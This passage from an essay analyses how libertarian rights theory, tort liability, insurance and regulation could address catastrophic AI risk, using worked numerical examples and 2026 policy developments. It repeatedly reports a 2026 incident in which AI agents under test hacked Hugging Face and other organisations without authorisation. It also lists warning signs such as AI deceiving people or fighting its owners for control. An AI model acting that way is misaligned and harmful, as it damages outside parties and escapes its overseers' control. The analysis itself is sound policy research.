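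If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the argument from fear is weak, because each person's risk of death rises by only 1 in 800,000. Nozick's reasoning still allows restraining the developer, because a company that earns $20bn can't pay for $100tn of damage. If the chance is 1 in 10, each person's added risk is 1 in 8,000, and many people would have good reason to be afraid. Training a frontier model is much closer to the unusual manufacturing process than to driving, so the public would probably owe the developer little or no compensation. The public might owe ordinary people something if the rules also stopped them running harmless programs on their own computers.

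Neither test is precise enough. People can fear something harmless, and they don't fear a danger they have never heard of. The test of ability to pay could also forbid too much, since no driver can compensate a pedestrian he kills. To allow driving, Nozick would need to say when a risk is too small to matter. Zwolinski (2014), in *Libertarianism and Pollution*, reviewed the attempts by Nozick, Rothbard and Eric Mack to deal with pollution and found none entirely successful.

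### A probability threshold

The most obvious way to do that is to choose a number. If rights belong to individuals, the number should apply to the risk that each person bears, which can be much smaller than the chance of the catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Added risk of death per person if 10 million would die | Added risk of death per person if everyone would die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
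| 1 in 10 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10 |

Governments already use thresholds of this kind. A 2010 circular from Britain's Department for Transport restricted new building near the ends of runways where a resident's risk of dying in a plane crash exceeded about 1 in 100,000 a year. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow the project in the running example if its chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, but not if it were 1 in 10. If the catastrophe were extinction, the limit would not allow the project at either probability.

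Nozick doubted that a believer in natural rights could justify any such number. In that tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so a threshold for expected harm could hardly be higher than a penny. If a statistical life is valued at $10m, a penny of expected harm corresponds to a 1 in 1 billion chance of death. A risk of 1 in 800,000 is 1,250 times as high, but there are many risks of that size that hardly anyone wants to ban.

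A limit on each project also lets small risks add up. A hundred projects that each add a 1 in 800,000 risk would together add a risk of about 1 in 8,000, even though each stays within the limit.

Imposing even a very small risk sometimes seems wrong. Suppose a man puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-shot revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The stranger's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000, well below the limit, but the man still seems to have wronged him. One explanation is that the man could have avoided the risk without giving anything up and had no good reason to impose it. A developer that skips the precaution has a better reason, since it saves $5bn, but it adds 18 times that amount in expected harm to other people.

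If this is why the man with the revolvers acts wrongly, the public may require the precaution even when the risk is 1 in 1,000. But reaching that conclusion requires weighing costs against benefits, which libertarians hoped to avoid by starting from rights. According to IEA's *Libertarianism and pollution*, Zwolinski welcomes a move in this direction and thinks a workable solution would push libertarians away from the absolutism of Ayn Rand, Rothbard and Nozick, towards the more moderate views of Adam Smith, David Hume and Hayek.

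### Reasonable belief and self-defence

The law of self-defence works without a numerical threshold. Roughly, you may use force if you reasonably believe you need it to stop an imminent attack, even if you are mistaken.

Libertarians disagree about whether it violates someone's rights to use force against him in the mistaken belief that he is a threat. Block and Block imagine a man who rushes at someone with a raised knife, shouting "Kill!" The other man shoots him dead, then learns that he was an actor rehearsing with a rubber knife. Block and Block call this legitimate self-defence. Fegley and Dominiak reply that the actor had done nothing forbidden, so the shooting violated his rights. Rothbard took the same view in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* of an 1896 case in which a shopkeeper facing a riot shot a plainclothes policeman who had come to help. If officials restrained a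 developer whose model turned out to be harmless, they could be excused under Block and Block's reasoning but would be the aggressors under Rothbard's.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe doesn't give anyone reason to believe that an attack is coming. Even at 1 in 10, a catastrophe probably won't happen, though nobody would accept those odds from a man aiming a revolver with one of its ten chambers loaded. Smith could say that the man's decision to aim at someone is what matters in that case, but people may also defend themselves against dangers that nobody intends. If a driver has fainted and his car is rolling towards you, you still have the right to push it off the road, even though he meant no harm.

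The requirement that an attack be imminent is a bigger obstacle. It usually makes sense because waiting does little harm, and the victim can often leave or call the police before an attack begins. But OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after they finished. If an AI system did something much worse, there might be no moment when the danger was obvious and somebody could still stop it. If the law requires imminence only as evidence that force is necessary, people shouldn't have to wait when waiting would remove their last chance to act. Fegley and Dominiak's example of the sleeping husband suggests that they would still require imminence in such cases.

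If we relax the requirement in this way, self-defence could justify restraint at a risk of 1 in 10, but restraint would be much harder to justify at 1 in 1,000. The restraint would also have to be proportionate, so requiring better containment would be easier to justify than closing the company.

However, self-defence is an individual right, and people's estimates of the danger differ widely. If everyone could act on their own estimate, anyone who thought the danger was great enough could claim a right to attack developers. Locke thought people should give up their private power to punish and leave disputes to a common judge. Someone who accepts the self-defence argument therefore has good reason to want a public body that examines the evidence and whose decisions bind everyone, which is much closer to regulation than Rothbard would have accepted.

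### Reciprocal risks

Another approach compares the risks that people impose on each other. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, called this idea reciprocity and used it to explain when someone should pay for an injury. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither can complain merely because the other flies. A person on the ground poses no comparable risk to the pilots, so if a plane falls on his house, the plane's owner should pay.

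This deals fairly well with Zwolinski's dilemma. Drivers mostly expose each other to similar risks, while the man with the revolver endangers a stranger who poses no similar risk to him. It also gives a clear answer about AI. About 7,000 pedestrians die on American roads each year, and there are roughly 240 million licensed drivers, so the average driver has about a 1 in 34,000 chance of killing a pedestrian in a year. The developer in the running example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million people. Ordinary people expose the developer to no similar risk, whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. Competing frontier developers impose such risks on each other, so they would have less ground for complaint against each other.

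Reciprocity gives odd results in some cases. Two neighbours who secretly played Russian roulette on each other would impose equal risks, but both would be acting wrongly. New technologies also tend to create one-sided risks at first. When few people owned cars, pedestrians bore a danger they did not impose on anyone.

Fletcher was writing about compensation, so under his rule early motorists would have compensated the people they hit but could have kept driving. Compensation isn't available when an accident could cost far more than the developer owns, or could kill everyone who might claim. Someone who accepts reciprocity must then either let the public restrain the developer beforehand, whether the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, or accept that the victims have a right with no remedy.

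## Liability and compulsory insurance instead of regulation

Many free-market writers who distrust regulators would let developers do as they like, provided they pay for the harm they cause. Liability fits premise 3 of the free-market argument better than any other remedy, because it makes those who choose bear the costs without requiring an official's approval. Most of the law involved is tort law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that a tort is basically any civil wrong, such as a car accident or a punch in the face, other than a breach of contract.

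### Chisholm's case for existing law

In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, an October 2026 article for the Foundation for Economic Education, Chisholm argues for going slowly on new rules. New technologies from printing to aeroplanes have set off panics that later faded. People notice risks more than benefits, so a deepfake makes headlines and an early cancer diagnosis doesn't. Regulators face hearings when a drug they approved kills someone, but not when they delay one that would have saved lives. Rules also have unintended effects. Chisholm cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers with seat belts drove more aggressively and so lost much of the gain in safety.

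His last reason, which he considers the most important, is that the law already covers AI. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and negligence law applies to developers and to the businesses that use their models. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Thousands of judges refine such law case by case, and Chisholm believes they will learn more from real disputes than a legislature can by trying to anticipate them.

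This applies Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge to courts, and it is persuasive for harms like the one in the Air Canada case. The passenger knew who had misled him, and the airline could easily pay the roughly C$650 in damages the tribunal awarded. After a catastrophe, the victims would not know who had caused the harm, and the company responsible could not easily pay for it.

Chisholm allows for exceptions. If a danger seems to need a rule before anyone gets hurt, he wants lawmakers to identify the danger, show why current law falls short, and tailor the remedy to what the law lacks.

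### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell provided a way to look for such gaps in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984). Regulation acts before an accident and liability acts after one, but both aim to make people careful. Shavell thought the choice between them depends on four things:

- whether companies or officials know more about the risk;
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do;
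- whether victims would actually sue;
- how much each system costs to run.

He expected knowledge and running costs usually to favour liability, and the other two to favour regulation.

AI developers know their own models and the cost of containing them better than officials do. Their advantage is smaller for catastrophes, whose probability nobody knows. Guerreiro and colleagues also found in their model that a developer that is too optimistic responds too weakly to the threat of damages. Shavell wrote that officials may know more than companies when understanding a risk takes expertise or research that no single company would pay for.

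Courts cost little when nothing goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones. But lawsuits are expensive. RAND, a research institute, estimated in 2005 that people injured by asbestos had received only about 42 cents of every dollar spent on the litigation. For catastrophic risk, these costs hardly affect the choice between liability and regulation. A precaution that prevents $90bn of expected harm is worth requiring even if the inspectors cost several billion.

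### Whether victims sue

The agent breaches of 2026 give some evidence on the third of Shavell's questions. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its models. Some of these organisations may not have known until then that there was anyone they could sue.

Hugging Face did know, but it didn't sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico. He asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100m worth of computing power, which researchers and developers would use to build cybersecurity tools. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs described them in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing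 OpenAI over the AI hack*. No victim of the 2026 breaches appears to have recovered damages by the start of December.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on September 29, after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's agents had not hacked LASST, but the group argues that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers. An OpenAI spokesman quoted by Playtech called the breach serious but the lawsuit baseless.

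California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on these claims. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay penalties. The penalties would not go to Hugging Face. For now, the hacked company pays for the cleanup, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

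For deterrence, it doesn't matter who receives the money, as long as OpenAI pays about as much as the harm it caused. It may pay more or less than that, because California's Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation and the total depends on how the court counts violations.

Lotz reports that a law California passed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, which gives the plaintiffs in both suits an advantage that earlier plaintiffs lacked. Victims elsewhere might face further obstacles, since American negligence law often allows compensation for financial losses only if someone was injured or property was damaged.

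### The judgment-proof problem

Even a victim who wins in court can collect only what the defendant has. Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell's "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) analyses how this affects safety.

Suppose the developer in the running example has $500bn in assets and would lose all of them after a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 without the $5bn precaution and 1 in 10,000 with it. The table shows the developer's expected loss in each case.

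| Most the developer could pay | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with the precaution | Saved by taking the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500bn | $0.5bn | $0.05bn | $0.45bn |
| $5.6tn | $5.6bn | $0.56bn | about $5bn |
| $100tn | $100bn | $10bn | $90bn |

With $500bn, the developer would spend $5bn to save $0.45bn, so it skips the precaution. The threat of damages would make the precaution worth buying only if the developer had assets of at least about $5.6tn or the danger were much greater. If the precaution always removes nine-tenths of the risk, a developer with $500bn buys it only when the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 90. Society should want it whenever the chance is above 1 in 18,000.

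The developer would skip the precaution even if courts awarded full damages instantly and without error. A company can make the problem worse by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, although courts sometimes let victims pursue the parent.

The problem disappears for smaller harms. A developer with $500bn can pay in full for a break-in that costs $50m, or for a thousand of them. Liability can therefore do much to reduce everyday AI harms but almost nothing to reduce the worst ones. A precaution against small accidents may also prevent large ones, but developers will invest in it only as far as the small accidents justify.

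### Strict liability

Negligence law requires a victim to show that the developer was careless, while strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between these rules as a core dispute.

Strict liability makes cases easier for claimants to win, which matters while there are few settled standards of reasonable care in AI development. It also makes companies pay for harm they cause despite being careful. Suppose a project would earn a developer $8bn after the cost of precautions, benefit no one else and still cause $10bn of expected harm. A careful developer would go ahead under negligence law because it would owe nothing for that harm. Strict liability would lead it to cancel the project, provided it could pay for the harm in full.

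But strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. With $500bn in assets, the developer of that project expects to pay only $0.05bn, so it goes ahead under either rule. In the running example, strict liability is slightly worse at encouraging the precaution. Taking the precaution saves the developer the full $0.5bn it expects to pay under negligence law, because a careful developer owes nothing, but only $0.45bn under strict liability. The difference is trivial beside the precaution's $5bn cost.

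American courts may not adopt the stricter rule. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that they are unlikely to do so under current law if they see AI as socially useful, though he thinks negligence law can still push companies to test better. Weil is more hopeful, and argues in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024) that courts could treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives and already carries strict liability.

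Some investors object that developers would pay for other people's wrongdoing. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warns in *a guide to crafting a liability regime* that lawsuits could impose "massive punishments" for what users do with general-purpose tools. When a fraudster uses a chatbot, it makes sense to pursue the fraudster first. But there was no such user to blame for the attack on Hugging Face.

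### Damages for near misses

Weil's more original proposal deals with harms that no court could compensate, such as extinction. He would have courts make developers pay for the risk of such harms when a smaller accident reveals it. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Patients are injured, and the case also shows that the developer released a system that it couldn't control and that might have done far worse. Weil would add punitive damages to reflect this larger danger, even if no human acted with malice or recklessness.

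Suppose, for instance, that the project in the running example also has a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss that does $1bn of damage, and that the precaution cuts this chance to 1 in 100. The precaution already saves the developer $0.45bn in expected damages for the catastrophe. To be worth buying, it must save another $4.55bn in expected damages for the near miss. Since it lowers the chance of a near miss by 9 percentage points, total damages of about $51bn for a near miss are enough. The developer can pay that, so it now buys the precaution.

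In this version, Weil's idea solves the judgment-proof problem by charging the developer for the risk of catastrophe after a smaller accident that it can survive. This works only if near misses happen before the catastrophe, are fairly common and have the same causes. Even if courts took all $500bn after any near miss, the precaution would be worth buying only if the chance of a near miss were at least about 1 in 100, or ten times the chance of the catastrophe.

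The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. Of the $51bn, only $1bn compensates the victims, a ratio of 50 to 1 between punishment and compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the Constitution. At 9 to 1, total damages for the near miss would be $10bn, which would bring the developer's saving to only $1.35bn. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, and nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe is outside the case. A statute might give such payments a firmer legal basis, but a legislature or a court would still have to put a price on catastrophic risk, as officials do with a Pigouvian tax.

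The economist Robin Hanson avoids that estimate in a 2023 blog post, "Foom Liability". ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind.) He proposes strict liability for certain harms, with damages set by the formula

D = (M + H) × F^N

where D is what the developer owes, H is the harm to the victims, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. Hanson's signs are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had owners who monitored it negligently, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property. M is a fixed amount that makes even a nearly harmless incident expensive, and F is the factor by which each sign multiplies the damages.

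The breach of Hugging Face arguably involved at least four of the signs: agency, deception, poor monitoring and theft. Suppose the harm was $10m and M is also $10m. If F is 2, OpenAI would owe 16 times $20m, or $320m. If F is 5, it would owe 625 times $20m, or $12.5bn. Hanson leaves M and F open, so people who accept his formula could still disagree widely about how much a company should owe. The formula's advantage is that a court has to decide only what happened, not how likely a global catastrophe was.

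Developers also have a reason to hide near misses if they must pay large damages for them. Bonta already accuses OpenAI of failing to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents, according to Lecher. If admitting a near miss could cost $51bn, many companies would be tempted to call it a software bug. Weil's and Hanson's proposals would probably need a reporting rule and someone to enforce it.

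### Compulsory insurance

Governments could also require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might do, much as most drivers must. Insurance can give a company a reason to prevent damage it couldn't afford to pay for. Suppose a small developer with $1bn in assets has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $10bn of damage, and a $50m precaution would remove nine-tenths of the risk. Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $1bn, so the precaution saves it $9m in expected damages, less than the precaution costs. If the developer must buy full insurance, and the insurer prices the policy accurately, the precaution cuts the premium by $90m, more than it costs.

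Compulsory insurance requires an insurer that can see whether the developer took the precaution. Otherwise, as Shavell showed, it can make things worse. The insurer charges every developer the same premium, so a developer gains nothing from taking care and no longer has even its own $1bn at risk.

Catastrophes are also too large to insure. To make the $5bn precaution in the running example worth buying, an insurer would have to cover about $5.6tn. The insurance broker Aon put the capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, at about $715bn at the end of 2024, about an eighth of that amount. In a catastrophe the insurer would go bankrupt too, so compulsory insurance raises the limit on what victims can collect but doesn't remove it.

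### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has renewed it several times, most recently in 2024, through 2065.

The operator of each large reactor must buy $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to about $166m per reactor, in annual instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide about $16bn. In a serious accident, operators must give up most of their legal defences, which comes close to strict liability. Operators are not liable for damage above the $16bn. Congress has promised to do whatever is necessary to compensate victims fully, but has not said where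 the money would come from.

The pooling is clever because each operator pays for the others' accidents and so has a reason to care how they run their plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants. Insurers paid about $71m for that accident, far below the limit. But $16bn would cover only a small part of the cost of a disaster like Fukushima, which Japan's government estimated in 2023 at ¥23.4tn, or more than $150bn.

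For AI, pooling would help more than the cap. If five developers with $500bn each covered one another's liabilities, $2.5tn would be available for damages, and the $5bn precaution would save the group $2.25bn in expected damages. That is still less than the precaution costs, but five times what a developer would save on its own. A cap of $16bn would cut the saving to less than $15m. Free-market critics have long called the nuclear cap a subsidy, and by the same reasoning a cap on AI liability would subsidize risk. The nuclear precedent also isn't a substitute for regulation, since a federal commission licenses and inspects every reactor.

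### What insurers offer for AI

Insurers have approached AI cautiously. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300m for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. The following month the paper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has since January 2026 offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

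One reason for caution about relying on insurance is that a single AI model can serve millions of customers, so one flaw could cause thousands of claims on the same day. Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn at the same time.

Insurers do cover narrower problems. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for AI tools that work worse than promised. These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI and do little for outsiders whom a developer might harm.

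Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI safer even where they do sell cover. In "The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance" (2025), they draw on the history of cyber insurance. Advocates hoped that insurers would learn which security measures work and charge lower premiums to customers who adopted them. After more than two decades, insurers still struggle to measure how secure their customers are, because good data are scarce and attackers keep changing their methods. AI has even less claims history, and its dangers change at least as fast.

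Liability can also reduce the evidence that insurers need. In "How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity" (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often take charge after a breach and discourage investigators from writing down their findings, because a plaintiff might obtain them. This may lower the company's legal bill, but it leaves everyone else with less to learn from the accident.

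Cyber insurance is an imperfect guide to insuring AI, because cyber insurers have thousands of ordinary companies to assess and there are only a handful of frontier developers. An insurer could afford to send experts to each developer, as nuclear insurers do when they inspect plants. But inspection works only if the experts can recognise a safe system, and nobody can yet answer the hardest questions about whether an AI system is safe.

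### The dispute between Sacks and Marcus

This academic comparison became a political dispute in September 2026, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, responded to Amodei's plan for pacing frontier AI development by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to. His post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), told them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". He thought they already faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he added, "If you can't control it, then don't do it."

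A few days later, Sacks shared an interview in which Joe Lonsdale, another technology investor, also argued that companies should pay for the damage they cause and attacked regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, agreed about liability but called the choice between the two a false dichotomy. He pointed out that aviation has both, and he doesn't think commercial flying would be safe without regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the National AI Office, said the same about cars, drugs and financial services.

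Marcus and Hawley had already argued about this at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue, and Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley answered that the threat is powerful anyway, asking "how would IBM like to be sued for a hundred billion dollars?" IBM would certainly want to avoid such a judgment, but $100bn is only one-thousandth of the damage in the running example.

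In 1984, Shavell had reached much the same conclusion as Marcus. He found that regulation and liability often work best together when companies might be unable to pay or might escape being sued. Officials can set a lower minimum standard than they would without liability, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to do more where they know it would help. If officials in the running example require the $5bn precaution, liability can still deal with the smaller harms they haven't thought of.

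But Sacks's worry that an approval process could supersede liability has a basis. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many lawsuits by injured patients. An AI law could have the same effect unless it said clearly that approval is no defence. Marcus could accept the need for such a clause without giving up his argument.

Product liability also covers less than Sacks implied. It applies mainly to products that companies sell, but the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was an internal one in testing.

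### Liability bills as of December 2026

Several proposals would make suits easier. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the federal computer crime law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable safeguards when they had reason to know that an agent could hack. The bill looks much more useful to a victim like Hugging Face than ordinary product liability.

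Murphy says the bill would make the heads of large AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". Prison is one answer to the judgment-proof problem, because an executive can lose years of freedom however few assets the company has. It works less well against a 1 in 1,000 risk, because most executives who took one would go unpunished.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for defective designs and missing warnings (Stone, 2026, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March 2026 would allow strict liability claims as well as negligence claims and would override contracts that unreasonably limit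 a developer's liability (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). None of these proposals had become law by the start of December.

New Jersey's A5607 would make chatbot providers strictly liable for injuries to users, even if the providers took all reasonable care. That would leave out most of the people at risk from a catastrophe. The bill had passed neither house of the legislature, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

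Other proposals would limit developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers publish information about their models.

The European Union has gone further than any of the American bills. From December 9, 2026, an EU directive treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Victims must still prove that the software was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The directive compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it to recover its own losses.

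Congress may act on AI liability in 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that company liability is among the Democrats' plans after their victory in November's elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate if every member voted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies some openings for bipartisan bills but describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

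## Whether developers already bear enough of the risk

Damages can't deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would cost far more than it owns, but the people who run the company would die too if its AI system killed everyone. If that prospect is enough to make them careful, premise 3 of the free-market argument holds for the very worst risks, where it looked weakest, and taxes and lawsuits aren't needed to deter those risks.

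### An AI that kills its makers

Matthew Barnett, who then studied AI trends at Epoch AI, made this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2024. Barnes (2024) had introduced a donor guide by the charity Founders Pledge in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The charity compared AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers, and argued that competition pushes even well-meaning ones to cut corners.

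Barnett replied in a comment that an existential risk threatens developers along with everyone else, so it is unclear why they would race dangerously if they were rational and fully informed. He accepted that AI has externalities, as any technology does. But he thought the main danger is that nobody can easily predict what AI will do over long periods, so developers may act unwisely out of ignorance. He wanted people to distinguish the two problems because a tax suits an externality, while the remedy for ignorance is research into how AI is likely to develop.

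We can test the objection by changing the catastrophe in the running example to extinction and keeping the other numbers. If the developer's 5,000 staff own the company and each values their own life at the usual $10m, their lives are together worth $50bn to them. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them is then an expected loss of $50m, against a profit of $20bn. The precaution would reduce that expected loss by $45m but cost $5bn. Each employee would be paying $1m to reduce their own expected loss by $9,000.

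If each life is again valued at $10m, the expected harm to the whole world is $80tn, so the staff bear about $1 of every $1.6m of it. The objection is even weaker for disasters short of extinction. In the original example, where the disaster kills 10 million people, the expected loss to all 5,000 staff combined is only about $62,500.

The answer changes if the risk is higher or the staff value their lives more, as wealthy people usually do. In an unfinished student draft, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) suggests that someone might accept a 3% risk of extinction to double an income of $1,000 a year, but not when that person already has $100,000. The $10m figure is also based on small risks, and most people would want much more than $1m to accept a 1 in 10 chance of death. The table shows when the staff would take the precaution for their own sake, assuming it always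 removes nine-tenths of the risk.

| Value each employee puts on staying alive | Staff buy the precaution if the risk without it is above | Staff cancel the project, even with the precaution, if the risk without it is above |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | 1 in 9 | never |
| $100m | 1 in 90 | 3 in 10 |
| $1bn | 1 in 900 | 3 in 100 |

Barnett's objection is therefore strong for developers who think the danger is great. Someone who believed the 10% from the surveys and valued their own life at $100m would buy the precaution without any prompting. But society should want it whenever the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 14 million. If the chance is between that and 1 in 900, staff who valued their lives at $1bn each would skip the precaution even if they knew the exact risk. Ignorance can make this worse, particularly if optimists are more likely to start AI companies.

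A defender of the objection could say that we should count the shareholders rather than the staff. If 100 million people owned the company through their pension funds, the precaution would cost each of them $50 and be worth $9,000 to each, so they should vote overwhelmingly for it. But managers mostly follow the share price, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction lowers it by only about a thousandth, however many shareholders would die.

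Developers may also care about other people. An employee who valued a stranger's life at a millionth of his own would count the rest of humanity as 8,000 extra lives, and the precaution would be worth $72m to him. Few people calculate their concern for others this way, but the example makes greed alone a poor explanation for recklessness about extinction, and rivalry is a better one.

### What a rival changes

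Suppose the staff value their lives at $100m each, think the chance of extinction is 1 in 10 and have no precaution available. A developer with no rivals would cancel the project, because the staff's expected loss of $50bn exceeds the $20bn profit. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will build an equally dangerous system if this developer doesn't. Cancelling then lowers the risk by only one percentage point, which is worth $5bn to the staff, and gives up $20bn, so they go ahead. The rival reasons the same way, although both would be better off if neither built a system.

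Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes this a direct reply to the shared-fate objection. Two players each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI first, at a cost of I. With probability π it is safe and worth V to the first player and nothing to the second. Otherwise both lose D. The payoffs are

first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. With the numbers above, the first developer expects to lose $30bn and the second $50bn, so each would rather be first. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases where players deploy even though they expect to lose. This region widens as D grows.

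The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys at the same moment with the same risk. If the rival is a year behind, holding back gains a year for safety research, and D no longer cancels. D also doesn't cancel if each new system adds its own danger, because a developer that stays out then removes its share of the danger whatever its rivals do. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint is stable once the expected loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas his are already in it.

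Concern for others can make the race worse. In Tan's model, a developer that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, equal to D times the difference in the probability of safety. A developer that expects to take the precaution, and expects its rival not to, would lower the chance of extinction by 9 in 10,000 by going first. If a life is valued at $10m, that reduction is worth $45m to staff who count only their own lives and $72tn to someone who counts everybody's. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who can't all be right that their own company is the safest.

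### More rivals and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, which most later models cite. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every level equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s, where s is the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. It values a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, so the model already assumes that all teams share the loss.

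If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each has a 1 in n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises that chance by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds x to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, at a cost of x/n. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra rivals make teams less careful because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own recklessness.

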